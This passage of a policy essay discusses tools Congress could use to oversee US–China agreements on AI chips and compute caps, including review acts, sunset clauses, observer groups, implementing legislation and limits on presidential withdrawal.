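A *review act* would give Congress time to examine an agreement before American concessions began. The Iran version delayed sanctions relief, but the executive found reasons not to apply it in 2026. Trade law offers another model, in which Congress often sets negotiating requirements in advance and promises a fast vote if the president follows them (Congressional Research Service, 2023). For AI, Congress could require any chip concession to come with verified accident reports. The president would then know what Congress would approve, but Beijing would know too, and an administration with other priorities might not negotiate at all. Some members already want congressional oversight of advanced chips through the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bipartisan bill described in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026).

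Congress can also state its aims in nonbinding recommendations. Such recommendations helped bring about the North Atlantic Treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service. They are easy to make, but a president can ignore them.

A *sunset clause* ends an agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it. This suits a compute cap, because better chips and training methods could make any figure obsolete within a few years. Governments may also accept a strict limit for two years that they would reject for twenty. But a useful agreement can expire while leaders are quarrelling about something else, as New START did. Congress could reduce this risk by approving one extension in advance. A hotline needs no end date, since neither side gives up much by keeping it open.

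Reporting duties are the least burdensome option. Congress could require the president to write down important spoken promises and could narrow the defence exemption. More reports would take officials' time and increase the risk of leaks. The Cato Institute (2026) also says that transparency does not amount to consent, but reports still help members of Congress decide when to demand more.

*Legislators who observe the talks* can raise objections before the text is final. In 1985 Senate leaders created a bipartisan Arms Control Observer Group, whose members travelled to the Geneva talks and heard from the negotiators. The Senate later approved the INF Treaty 93–5, although Reagan's reputation as a hawk probably helped at least as much as the group did. But observers could also leak American positions or bargain for unrelated favours. A group for AI talks should include House members, because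 a compute cap would probably need a statute.

*Implementing legislation* turns an international promise into domestic law. Opinio Juris' *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008) argues that this can make a congressional–executive agreement more durable than a treaty. If a president leaves a treaty, its direct effect in American law disappears, but a statute can remain because it does not depend entirely on the agreement. However, if China left an agreement to cap compute and the statute remained, only American companies would have to obey the cap. Congress could let the cap lapse if China withdrew or inspectors confirmed a serious breach, but keep it in force if an American president simply changed his mind.

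Congress could also forbid the president to withdraw alone. It did this for NATO in 2023, requiring either the Senate's advice and consent or an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). Nobody knows whether such a ban would hold, because the executive branch still maintains that Congress cannot restrict withdrawal from treaties, as Brookings' *Congress's control over treaty exit* notes. A ban would be more likely to hold if the agreement were based on a statute. It should still let the president suspend American compliance immediately if China cheated.
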